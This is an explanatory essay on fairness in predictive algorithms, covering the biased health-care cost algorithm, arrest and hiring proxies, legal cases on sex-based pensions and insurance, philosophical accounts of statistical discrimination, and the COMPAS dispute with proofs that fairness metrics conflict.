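Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, bills, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of whom had insurance. They then compared Black and white patients who had the same score.

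The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and white patients with the same scores went on to cost similar amounts. Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients with the same scores also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anemia. Based on earlier clinical research, the average difference in blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

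These results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whichever reasons matter most, they conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

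Counting patients by race would not have revealed a problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they seemed to be benefiting from the program. Jacobs and Wallach treat a share of about 18% as suspiciously low, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ill the patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate what share of the patients selected by an unbiased algorithm would be Black. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but it describes an ideal correction, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no hospital knows when it assigns places.

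### The effect of changing the target

In a more practical experiment, the researchers kept the method and changed only the target. They trained three models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

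| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients then accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs. A developer comparing these models on ordinary performance measures could have defended any of them, and might not have noticed how different the selected patients were.

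Doctors had the final say on many enrollments, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Enrolling the same number of patients, starting with those predicted to be in the worst health, would have given 29.2%.

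The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training procedure but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

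### Since 2019

How far the industry has followed is less clear. Obermeyer was still discussing its progress in June 2026, in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). Some developers still judge their models by cost. Managed Healthcare Executive's conference report *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) describes AI models that identified 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods. That is an improvement for an insurer planning its budget. But if a care program used the same models to decide who needs help, the 41% figure would not measure how many of the sickest patients it had found.

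*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for catching the problem early, and tests it on the choice between the same three targets. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased target. A hospital could therefore compare targets before building a full model, provided it has recorded data for a good one.

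*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care program and shows that when the target is biased, an extra input can improve predictions of that target but worsen the decisions based on them. For example, distance to the nearest clinic may help a model predict spending because people who live far away see doctors less often. Adding distance would lower the scores of patients who already struggle to get care.

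Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, uses predicted spending to set payments, so low past spending on a group can lead to low future payments for it. Reitsma (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, describes two methods that set fairer spending levels. On data from more than 4.3 million people, both met their fairness targets without making the predictions worse.

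This only helps if hospitals check their tools for inequity. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist wants health systems to audit a tool before they buy it, when they have the most influence over the vendor.

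### Arrests for crime, past hiring for ability

COMPAS, the criminal risk score, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The usual worry is that police arrest Black people more readily, so an arrest-based score exaggerates their risk. Good evidence supports this for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. Researchers have therefore often treated arrest for violent crime as a safer outcome to predict.

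Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that assumption on police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the records included whether the police made an arrest. For murder and rape, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders within the same state. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, mostly because police forces that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made fewer arrests.

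For these crimes, arrest records miss more of the offences by Black people, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. The study covers only crimes the police knew about, and the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes the researchers included. A developer who assumed that arrests always overstate Black offending and lowered every score would make some scores less accurate.

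Hiring models often learn from the employer's own past decisions. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes an Amazon recruiting model that marked down applications from women's colleges, and an admissions program at St George's medical school that learned, from earlier decisions, to screen out women and ethnic minorities. Both were accurate in a sense, because they reproduced what earlier selectors had done. The fraud model used by Britain's welfare department instead learned from claims that contained an inaccuracy, whether from fraud or an honest mistake.

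Managers' biases can affect performance reviews, even though reviews look like a better prediction target than hiring decisions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that predicts applicants' future review scores and checks its model with standard fairness measures. If managers underrate women, the model can still pass every check because the checks use the same reviews.

### Why a second measure is necessary

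The hospital in the invented example has only each patient's score, group and bill. Group B's bills are lower, which could be because B's patients get less care for the same illness, or because they are healthier and get the same care as everyone else. The bills could be identical in both cases. Accuracy, calibration and error rates would then also be identical, since the hospital calculates them from those three facts, and collecting more bills would not show which explanation is true. If B's patients are healthier, the program is working properly. If they get less care, it is turning away 100 people who are as ill as others it admits.

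A blood test might. The hospital can collect a second measure of illness, *H*, from a sample of patients and compare its average between groups at each score:

$$E[H \mid R, A] = E[H \mid R, B].$$

If two groups with equal scores differ in how ill they are, the score does not indicate the same level of illness for both. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the algorithm this way, without needing to know how it worked inside.

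The second measure has to be independent, meaning that it does not share the first one's fault. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores based on arrests, which would give a false sense of security. Counts of chronic conditions are not fully independent of spending either, because patients who never see a doctor are not diagnosed. If that happens more often to Black patients, the true gap in the care program was larger than the reported one. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are useful because they depend less on a doctor's judgement, though they too exist only for patients who came in.

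Sometimes a good second measure is impossible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes quantities that people could measure but do not, such as detailed health needs, from those that nobody can fully observe, such as all the crimes a person commits. To study crime, researchers can survey victims or ask people about their own offending. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that in arrest data, but Fogliato and colleagues note that this does not show that every offence is equally likely to end in an arrest.

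Coston proposes a test for cases where the true target is unavailable. The developer names a quantity the model should not predict, such as gender, and one or more acceptable proxies, such as grades. The model passes if its average loss, after calibration to each outcome, is lower for every acceptable proxy than for the forbidden quantity. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference.

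This test would probably not have exposed the fault in the care algorithm if race had been the forbidden quantity, because average scores barely differed by race. They were at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. The fault was that Black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill. To find it, the developer would have had to suspect that cost was the wrong quantity to predict and compare it with a measure of illness.

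### Choosing between imperfect targets

The manufacturer had a reasonable defence. The program was partly meant to save money. Costs are recorded carefully for everyone, while health has many dimensions and no agreed measure, and any replacement for cost would have its own faults. Cost was also the industry standard, which the Society of Actuaries had used to rank ten leading algorithms.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education. The data scientists usually had to use data collected for another purpose. When choosing a target to predict, they weighed its validity against its simplicity, how well a model could predict it, whether it would work elsewhere, and the time and money it would require. If a target proved hard to predict, they might swap it for an easier one. That is sensible when both targets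 measure the same thing equally well, but it can also produce a model that accurately predicts the wrong quantity.

All targets have errors, so the choice depends on how those errors affect the decision. Total cost is a good target for an insurer setting aside money to pay next year's bills. It is a poor one for a care program, even one that exists to save money, because these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care. Avoidable costs fit that purpose better. Someone who thinks the program should manage chronic illness has a reason to prefer counts of active conditions. Using those counts also raises the share of selected patients who are Black, but that alone does not justify the choice, since a target could raise that share and still select the wrong patients.

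It also matters who bears the errors. If a condition led to $1,750 of spending on average in both groups, with random variation between patients, some people would lose a place by bad luck, but neither group would systematically need to be sicker to get one. Gruber and colleagues, cited in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), show that random errors can still bias a model trained on them. A target can also miss conditions that mainly affect one group. For example, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a general definition of pregnancy complications that overlooks fibroids, a particular concern for Black mothers.

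When developers cannot avoid a doubtful target, they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, police rearrested 15% of people returning from prison to the first neighbourhood and 8% of those returning to the second. If police catch between half and three quarters of reoffenders in each place, the true rates are 20–30% and 11–16%, so the first neighbourhood's rate is higher throughout these ranges. But if police might catch only 40% in the second, its true rate could be 20%, and the difference could disappear. A court that cannot rule out the 40% figure has no good basis for treating the two groups differently.

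The care program should help the patients who would benefit most, but even a perfect measure of illness would not identify them. Its designers assumed that these were the sickest patients, but some very ill patients may be beyond the help of an extra nurse, while others with milder illness could avoid a crisis with that help. Identifying who would benefit requires evidence of how the program affects different patients, ideally from an experiment. Predictions of health or costs cannot provide that evidence. Some data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had abandoned projects when no available data came close enough to what they wanted to predict.

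## Whether an accurate generalisation about a group can wrong a person

A pension fund needs to know how long its members will live. It can measure this directly, unlike a hospital that predicts bills when it cares about illness, and its figures can be correct for every group. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power's fund paid the same monthly pension to retired men and women with the same salary and years of service, but women lived a few years longer on average, so their pensions cost more. The Department therefore deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's.

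### The pension ruling and its European counterpart

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was unlawful to make female employees contribute more than men to a pension fund, although both sides accepted that women as a class live longer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die sooner than the average man, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. These women took home less pay throughout their careers and got nothing back for it in retirement. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, concluded that even a true generalisation does not justify "disqualifying an individual to whom the generalization does not apply".

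The Department objected that men would subsidise women if both were charged the same. It had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If they all earned the same, and men paid $100 a month and women $114.84, a single rate that raised the same total would be $102.47. Each woman would pay $12.37 less a month and each man $2.47 more.

The Court agreed that equal charges would make men pay something towards women's pensions, but denied that this was unfair. In any group plan, people who turn out to be cheap to insure pay for those who turn out to be expensive. Unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones, and heavy smokers may subsidise people with healthier habits. The Department itself charged men and women equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer. Stevens also pointed out that actuaries could draw up life expectancy tables by race. A white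 baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, but nobody thought the Act allowed employers to vary take-home pay on that basis.

Under this narrow ruling, an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy the best pension they could find on the open market, where insurers were free to take sex into account. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented, found this close to contradictory. The Court also refused to order refunds, partly because pension administrators could reasonably have believed the practice was legal.

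European law reached a similar result in a different way. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states keep differences that were based on accurate data. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged this exemption. The Council of the European Union defended it by arguing that men and women are not in comparable situations if their risks differ. In March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the directive itself treated their situations as comparable. An exemption with no time limit defeated the directive's purpose, so the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

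The court's adviser, Kokott (2010), had made a broader argument in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She accepted that insurers may assess risk by group, because exact predictions for one person are difficult or impossible. But she argued that sex, like race, is a trait people cannot influence, and that insurers were using it as a convenient substitute for things that actually affect risk, such as work, diet and smoking. She compared this to basing health insurance premiums on skin colour because skin cancer is more common in some groups.

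Neither judgment settles the ethical question, because both courts applied a rule against sex discrimination that legislators had already made. Someone who thinks the rule is mistaken can still accept both rulings as law.

### The argument that nobody is wronged

The case for practices like the Department's has three premises:

1. The generalisation is true.
2. No better evidence about the person is available at a reasonable cost.
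3. Acting on the best available evidence wrongs nobody.

It follows that the Department wronged nobody. Burger's dissent comes close to this argument. He agreed that an employer may not turn a woman away from heavy labour because most women are less strong, since she can prove her strength. But no woman can prove when she will die, so he thought using the statistics treated each woman as individually as possible.

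Economists call this kind of treatment statistical discrimination: treating a person differently because of a generalisation, possibly true, about a group the person belongs to. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how employers without any dislike of a group might still treat its members worse. In Phelps's version, an employer sees an applicant's test score, knows that the test is imperfect, and combines the score with the average for the applicant's group:

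estimated ability = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences in ability. Suppose the average ability is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and r is 0.6. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 in group A and 62 in group B. If abilities and test errors follow bell curves, both estimates are right on average for applicants with that score. But two people with a true ability of 70, one in each group, will also get estimates of 66 and 62 on average, so the person in group B is rated four points lower than an equally able person in group A because of other people's results.

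A more reliable test reduces the loss. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. In the pension case, no test can tell how long a healthy employee will live, so reliability is close to zero and the estimate is almost entirely the group average.

Two other cases help test the argument. In one, a court usher mistakes a Black lawyer for a defendant. In the other, an insurer charges an 18-year-old driver more than a 50-year-old.

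### Whether the generalisation is true, and why

Some generalisations reflect coincidences in the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A model trained on these records may give the next applicant named Jamila a lower score, although her name has no bearing on whether she will repay. If every lender trains its model on the same records, she cannot borrow anywhere.

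People also confuse one true generalisation with another. The usher may know that many defendants are Black, but he needs to know what share of the Black people who enter the building are defendants. That share could be low if the court employs many Black lawyers and clerks.

A generalisation can also be true because people act on it. Suppose a training course costs $5,000 and leads to a job that pays $20,000 more. Employers hire half of the trained applicants from group A but only a fifth of those from group B, because they believe that few people in group B have the skills. On average, the course is worth $10,000 to someone in group A but only $4,000, less than it costs, to someone in group B. People in group B sensibly don't take it, which makes the employers' belief correct. Arrow used this kind of feedback to explain how two groups with the same natural ability could end up with different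 skills.

Criminal sentencing may work in a similar way. Suppose people with a certain criminal history reoffend 20% of the time if a court releases them and 30% of the time if it imprisons them. A model gives them a risk score of 30%, the court imprisons them all, and 30% reoffend. The score matches the records exactly, but because the court released none of them, the records cannot show that only 20% would have reoffended if released. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence from Philadelphia that imprisonment raises later convictions, so that disadvantage builds up among people whom courts consider high-risk.

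A defender can reply that this is not the individual employer's fault. A small firm that hires untrained workers from group B will lose money without changing anyone's decision to train. That is a good reason to address the problem through law or public policy. It is a weaker excuse for a state that uses one risk score to sentence thousands of people, because the state's own decisions help produce the figures it relies on.

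This objection does not apply to the pension, because charging women more does not make them live longer. It hardly applies to the driver either. It may apply to the lawyer, if enough such incidents discourage Black students from entering the profession.

### Whether better evidence is available

The usher can usually see better evidence than the group's base rate. Suppose 100 Black people enter a courthouse, 80 of them defendants and 20 of them lawyers. The usher would be right 80% of the time if he took them all for defendants. But suppose 18 of the lawyers and only four of the defendants are wearing dark suits and carrying case files. Of these 22 people, 82% are lawyers. An usher who still assumes that someone with a suit and case files is a defendant is ignoring evidence he can easily see.

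A lawyer who arrives in cycling clothes is a harder case. Of the 78 people without suits and files, 76 are defendants, so the usher's guess would be right 97% of the time. He could still ask. Asking would take him a few seconds, but the lawyer would bear the consequences of a mistake, so the usher is badly placed to judge alone whether asking is worth the trouble.

Insurers can also collect better evidence about drivers. The European Commission's *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* (2012) gives driving behaviour as an example of what insurers may use instead of sex. But a new driver has no record, and monitoring takes time and money. Kokott answered that practical difficulty does not justify relying on a person's sex for convenience. That works as a legal argument about sex, but an insurer that could use only perfect evidence would have to charge everyone the same.

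Individual evidence would not have been much use for the pension, but the Department had not used the best group evidence. A study that Stevens cites found that 20-year-old American men around 1950 could expect to live to 70.9 if they were married and 60.6 if divorced. That gap is larger than the racial one, and smoking also affects life expectancy, but the Department varied its charges only by sex. To act on the best available evidence, it would have had to sort its employees by marital status, smoking and race too. It could also have avoided predictions about individuals by charging everyone the average, as it did for the death benefit.

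Pooling men and women also disadvantages some people. The average claim for an 18-year-old British driver was £4,400 for men and £2,700 for women, according to the National Law Review. If equal numbers of each bought insurance and claimed equally often, a shared premium would reflect an average claim of £3,550, which is 31% above the women's average and 19% below the men's. After the European ruling, young women's premiums rose by an average of 22.1%, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013), though this figure covers less than a month. The law firm CMS, in *European Court rules “No Go” to differential gender pricing and benefits*, expected men to receive smaller annuities, which are regular payments for life, because insurers could no longer take men's shorter life expectancy into account.

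A ban on using one group label also leaves other predictors in place. Lex and Spindler, who studied data from a car insurer, note that price differences between men and women can persist under the European ban for two reasons. Some characteristics affect risk in their own right and happen to differ between the sexes, while others are proxies for sex.

### The right to be treated as an individual

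Most objections concern the third premise, that a decision based on the best available evidence wrongs nobody. Stevens's reasoning suggests that people have a right to be treated as individuals. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that no one can avoid generalising. A court that believes an eyewitness, for example, relies on the generalisation that eyewitnesses are usually right. Liu and Liang (2020), who defend respect for individuality, quote Schauer's claim that an apparently individual judgment is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) describes his defence of insurance pricing, which most drivers accept as a fact of life. According to Times Higher Education's *Stop and search the whole gang*, a review of his book, he concludes that people who lose out because of such categories have no grounds for complaint.

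Schauer correctly argues that a ban on generalising would rule out nearly every decision. A risk model with 500 inputs describes a defendant in far more detail than a judge's rule of thumb, but it still compares the defendant with other people. The right to be treated as an individual therefore has to mean something narrower than a ban on generalising.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available about them, whether statistical or not. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen discuss this proposal using the example of an admissions officer who throws away Muhammad's application because his name suggests a group with a higher crime rate. On this proposal, the officer fails to treat Muhammad as an individual because he ignores the rest of the application. But the proposal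 turns the right to be treated as an individual into a general duty to be careful with evidence, which a careless weather forecaster would also violate. It also gives Muhammad no grounds for complaint once the officer has read everything.

*Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson, 2013) instead bases the right to be treated as an individual on autonomy. People shape their lives through their choices, and decision-makers owe it to them to recognise this. A 2020 article by Eidelson describes the requirement as taking due account of what a person's "self-defining choices" reveal. This allows generalisation and even some inferences from race. But becoming a lawyer takes years of deliberate effort, and the usher treats the lawyer as if skin colour mattered more.

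This answers Schauer, because the complaint is no longer that the usher generalised. An inference from a law degree is also a generalisation, but it takes the person's choices into account. The pension is harder to fault on this view, because the Department ignored smoking for men as well as women, and much of a person's lifespan has nothing to do with choice. Munch and Knudsen also object that wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy without necessarily overlooking their individuality, so violating autonomy and failing to treat someone as an individual cannot be the same thing. On their own account, a person is treated as an individual when others pay attention to what that person believes, wants and intends.

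Courts have sometimes enforced a right of this kind. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, recounts the case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips. The trial court estimated the total by multiplying the amount found on him by eight. Shonubi appealed, and the appeal court sent the case back. Prosecutors then used statistics on other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back again because the figures were about drug trafficking in general, not about what Shonubi had done.

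Jorgensen argues that the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Crimes committed by other members of a person's group do not weaken that person's claim against extra searches or a longer sentence. The state may use a predictor only if people can deliberately control it and can find out that the state uses it. The benefits to those same people must also outweigh any burden they cannot avoid. Race, sex, a poor education and a home in a high-crime neighbourhood all fail this test. Large purchases of ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs, might pass. Police often want to keep their predictors secret so that criminals cannot avoid them, but Jorgensen replies that if a predictor is closely tied to a crime, avoiding it makes the crime harder to commit.

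Jorgensen developed these conditions for criminal law. Extended to pensions, they explain the result in *Manhart* well: women could not avoid the extra charge, and those who died early got nothing in return for it. Age pricing is less clear. Nobody controls their age, but everyone who drives for long enough pays both the higher and the lower rate. A driver who pays £1,500 a year for five years and £400 a year for the next 45 pays the same total as with a flat premium of £510 a year. A woman who pays more for her pension because of her sex never gets the lower rate. Still, the equal lifetime total is little help to an 18-year-old who needs a car for work and cannot afford £1,500 now.

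### When a mistake would be serious

Another objection comes from moral encroachment, the view that a belief about someone can require more evidence when being wrong would be morally worse. A guess that is right 97% of the time may be good enough for choosing the fastest queue, but not for believing that a Black man in a courthouse is a defendant. In a version described by Mudry (2022), others have a moral reason to take seriously the possibility that this person is an exception, which group statistics cannot rule out. On this view, the usher is entitled to be 97% confident that the man is a defendant, but not to believe it outright.

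Critics reply that morality cannot change what the evidence supports. The 76 defendants out of 78 are the same whether a mistake would be insulting or harmless. They would place the moral cost in the decision to act. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a defendant, *b* the benefit of treating a defendant as one straight away, and *c* the harm of treating a lawyer that way. The usher should act on his guess only if

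*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the insult is 50 times as bad as a short delay, the threshold is 50/51, or 98%, and his 97% is too low. This is the result believers in moral encroachment want, and it requires no change to the rules of evidence. They can reply that a belief may wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. For example, a colleague who privately assumes that the lawyer is a criminal seems to have done something wrong, even if he is always polite.

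Jorgensen suggests a requirement that people on either side could accept. Before harming someone, a decision-maker needs confidence that is both high and resilient, meaning that little new information could bring it below the threshold. The usher's 97% confidence is high but not resilient, because it would fall sharply if he saw the man's name on the list of lawyers. It would be much more resilient if he had already found the name on the list of defendants. The more serious the harm, the more resilient the confidence must be.

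For predictive models, the dispute makes little practical difference. A model outputs a probability and people decide what to do with it, and both sides want a court to require stronger evidence before detaining someone than before sending a reminder. Moral encroachment also does not support the Los Angeles women's case, because the Department did not need to believe that any particular woman would live long. Similarly, a car insurer does not need to believe that a particular 18-year-old will crash.

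### Carrying past injustice forward

Accurate data can record the effects of injustice. Black Americans have less wealth and income on average than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination, so a bank that correctly predicts repayment will reject Black applicants more often. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman argues that this gives the bank a moral reason not to act on the prediction, because people who deal with victims of an injustice should try not to carry it forward or spread it into another part of the victims' lives. The reason can be outweighed, for instance if the loans would ruin the bank. Hellman adds that predictive models may compound more injustice than was possible before, because institutions can base more decisions on more data.

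Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that racial inequality in risk assessment comes from prediction itself, because all prediction infers the future from the past. A different model would therefore not necessarily help, and removing inputs that correlate with race is at best a superficial remedy.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that there is a problem but doubts Hellman's explanation of it. He thinks the main concern is the future harm to society from decisions that keep wealth and status aligned with race. In his view, banks should care about that harm whatever caused the alignment.

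Suppose two people who are equally likely to repay a loan apply to a bank. One is poor because a court wrongly imprisoned him for ten years, and the other because a fire destroyed her business. Under Hellman's principle, the bank has an extra reason to lend to the man, although neither loan would affect inequality between groups. Many people will find this persuasive. But the bank caused neither misfortune and the woman needs the money just as much, so she can ask why he should come first. If there is no good answer, Eidelson's doubts are justified.

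On either view, the lawyer has a complaint. If discrimination helps explain why so many of the Black people in the courthouse are defendants, the usher's assumption makes the lawyer bear some of the effects of that discrimination. The pension and young-driver cases are different, because women's longer lives and young drivers' accidents do not result from injustice against those groups.

### Outputs that demean people

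Some outputs seem wrong because of what they express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes findings by Safiya Noble, that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography, and by Latanya Sweeney, that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to bring up a result about an arrest record. A search company might defend such results as accurate predictions of what users will click. Noble and others consider them unfair even if the frequencies are real.

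The source of the wrong is less clear. If the results do wrong by spreading a stereotype, the wrong depends on how people react to them, which researchers could study. If the results are demeaning in themselves, they are wrong even when nobody's opinion changes. The second view fits the lawyer's case, since the insult does not depend on a bystander hearing it. But people disagree about what is demeaning. Justice Blackmun, who wrote separately in *Manhart*, called life expectancy a "nonstigmatizing" factor, while Stevens thought that sorting employees by sex tends to preserve traditional assumptions about them. Lennie (2025) objects that accounts based on demeaning treatment pay too little attention to how people's social surroundings limit their autonomy.

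### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the three cases. For the lawyer, it assumes the harder version, in which he arrives in cycling clothes.

| Account | Higher pension charge for women | Black lawyer taken for a defendant | Higher premium for an 18-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available evidence wrongs nobody | No wrong, if sex was the best evidence | Wrong only because the usher could have asked | No wrong |
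| Respect for a person's choices (Eidelson) | Weak objection | Wrong | Wrong if the insurer ignores a record of careful driving |
| Fair burdens (Jorgensen), extended beyond criminal law | Wrong | Wrong | Fails on control, but may even out over a lifetime |
| Moral encroachment | No objection | Wrong | No objection |
| Compounding injustice (Hellman) | No objection | Wrong if past injustice explains the figures | No objection |
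| Self-fulfilling prediction | No objection | Possible objection | No objection |
| Demeaning treatment | Disputed | Wrong | No objection |

The lawyer's case is the easiest, but the accounts imply different remedies. A rule that ushers must ask everyone would fix the problem if the fault is that the usher didn't ask. If the fault is that the assumption perpetuates past injustice, the rule would spare the lawyer the insult but would not address the larger problem.

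The accounts differ most on the pension case. Under several of the best-known explanations of wrongful discrimination, the women of Los Angeles have little or no complaint. Anyone who thinks the Court was ethically as well as legally right needs a different kind of reason. The most promising is that people should not have to pay more because of a trait they cannot change when they may get nothing in return. That reason also counts against charging young men more for car insurance, and it makes pricing by age acceptable only if it is enough for the charges to balance out fairly over a lifetime.

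The accounts would also conflict, in a different way, over pension tables by race. If nonwhite workers could expect fewer years of retirement than white workers, accurate tables would charge them less. Suppose past injustice partly explains their shorter lives. An equal charge would then make them pay for years of pension that fewer of them will live to collect, so Hellman's principle gives the employer a reason to use the racial tables, while Stevens's reasoning rules them out. Both count against racial tables in life insurance, where a shorter life expectancy means a higher premium.

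## What fairness between groups requires of a model

The lawyer, the young driver and the women of Los Angeles all object that someone treated them as typical members of a group. People also complain that a model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group than on another. The most influential complaint of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk score that many American courts consult in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. That complaint prompted proofs that several reasonable standards of fairness conflict, and philosophers still disagree about which, if any, a fair model must meet.

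### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 137 questions, none of them about race. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. As Green recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label.

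Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among defendants labeled high-risk, similar shares of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend, so a judge could read the label the same way for both. Some critics also challenged details of ProPublica's analysis, but the main disagreement was over which comparison matters. Hellman explains in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that Northpointe compared how often defendants with the same score reoffended, while ProPublica compared the scores given to defendants with the same outcome.

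ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. Northpointe compared positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

### Why a model usually cannot pass both tests

Suppose a share *p* of a group has the outcome. The model finds a share 1 − FNR of these people, where FNR is the false negative rate, so its true positives make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

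$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
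| Do not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

People can disagree about whether the model is fair, because a flag is right 70% of the time in both groups, but a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making the groups differ in PPV or in the share of reoffenders missed. Flagging another 120 harmless people in the second group would raise its false positive rate to 30%, but only half of the people flagged in that group would then be reoffenders. Alternatively, the developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 13% and keep its PPV at 70%. The model would then miss 70% of the reoffenders in the first group, compared with 30% in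 the second.

Even a modest difference in base rates can produce a large difference in false positive rates. Hellman cites government figures on prisoners released by 30 states in 2005. Within nine years, police had arrested 86.9% of the Black prisoners and 80.9% of the white ones. If a model had equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups, that six-point difference would make its false positive rate 57% higher for Black prisoners. These are arrest rates, so they may misstate the difference in offending.

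The proof for risk scores is just as short. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of people who do not. If the scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. The equation can then hold for both groups only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction.

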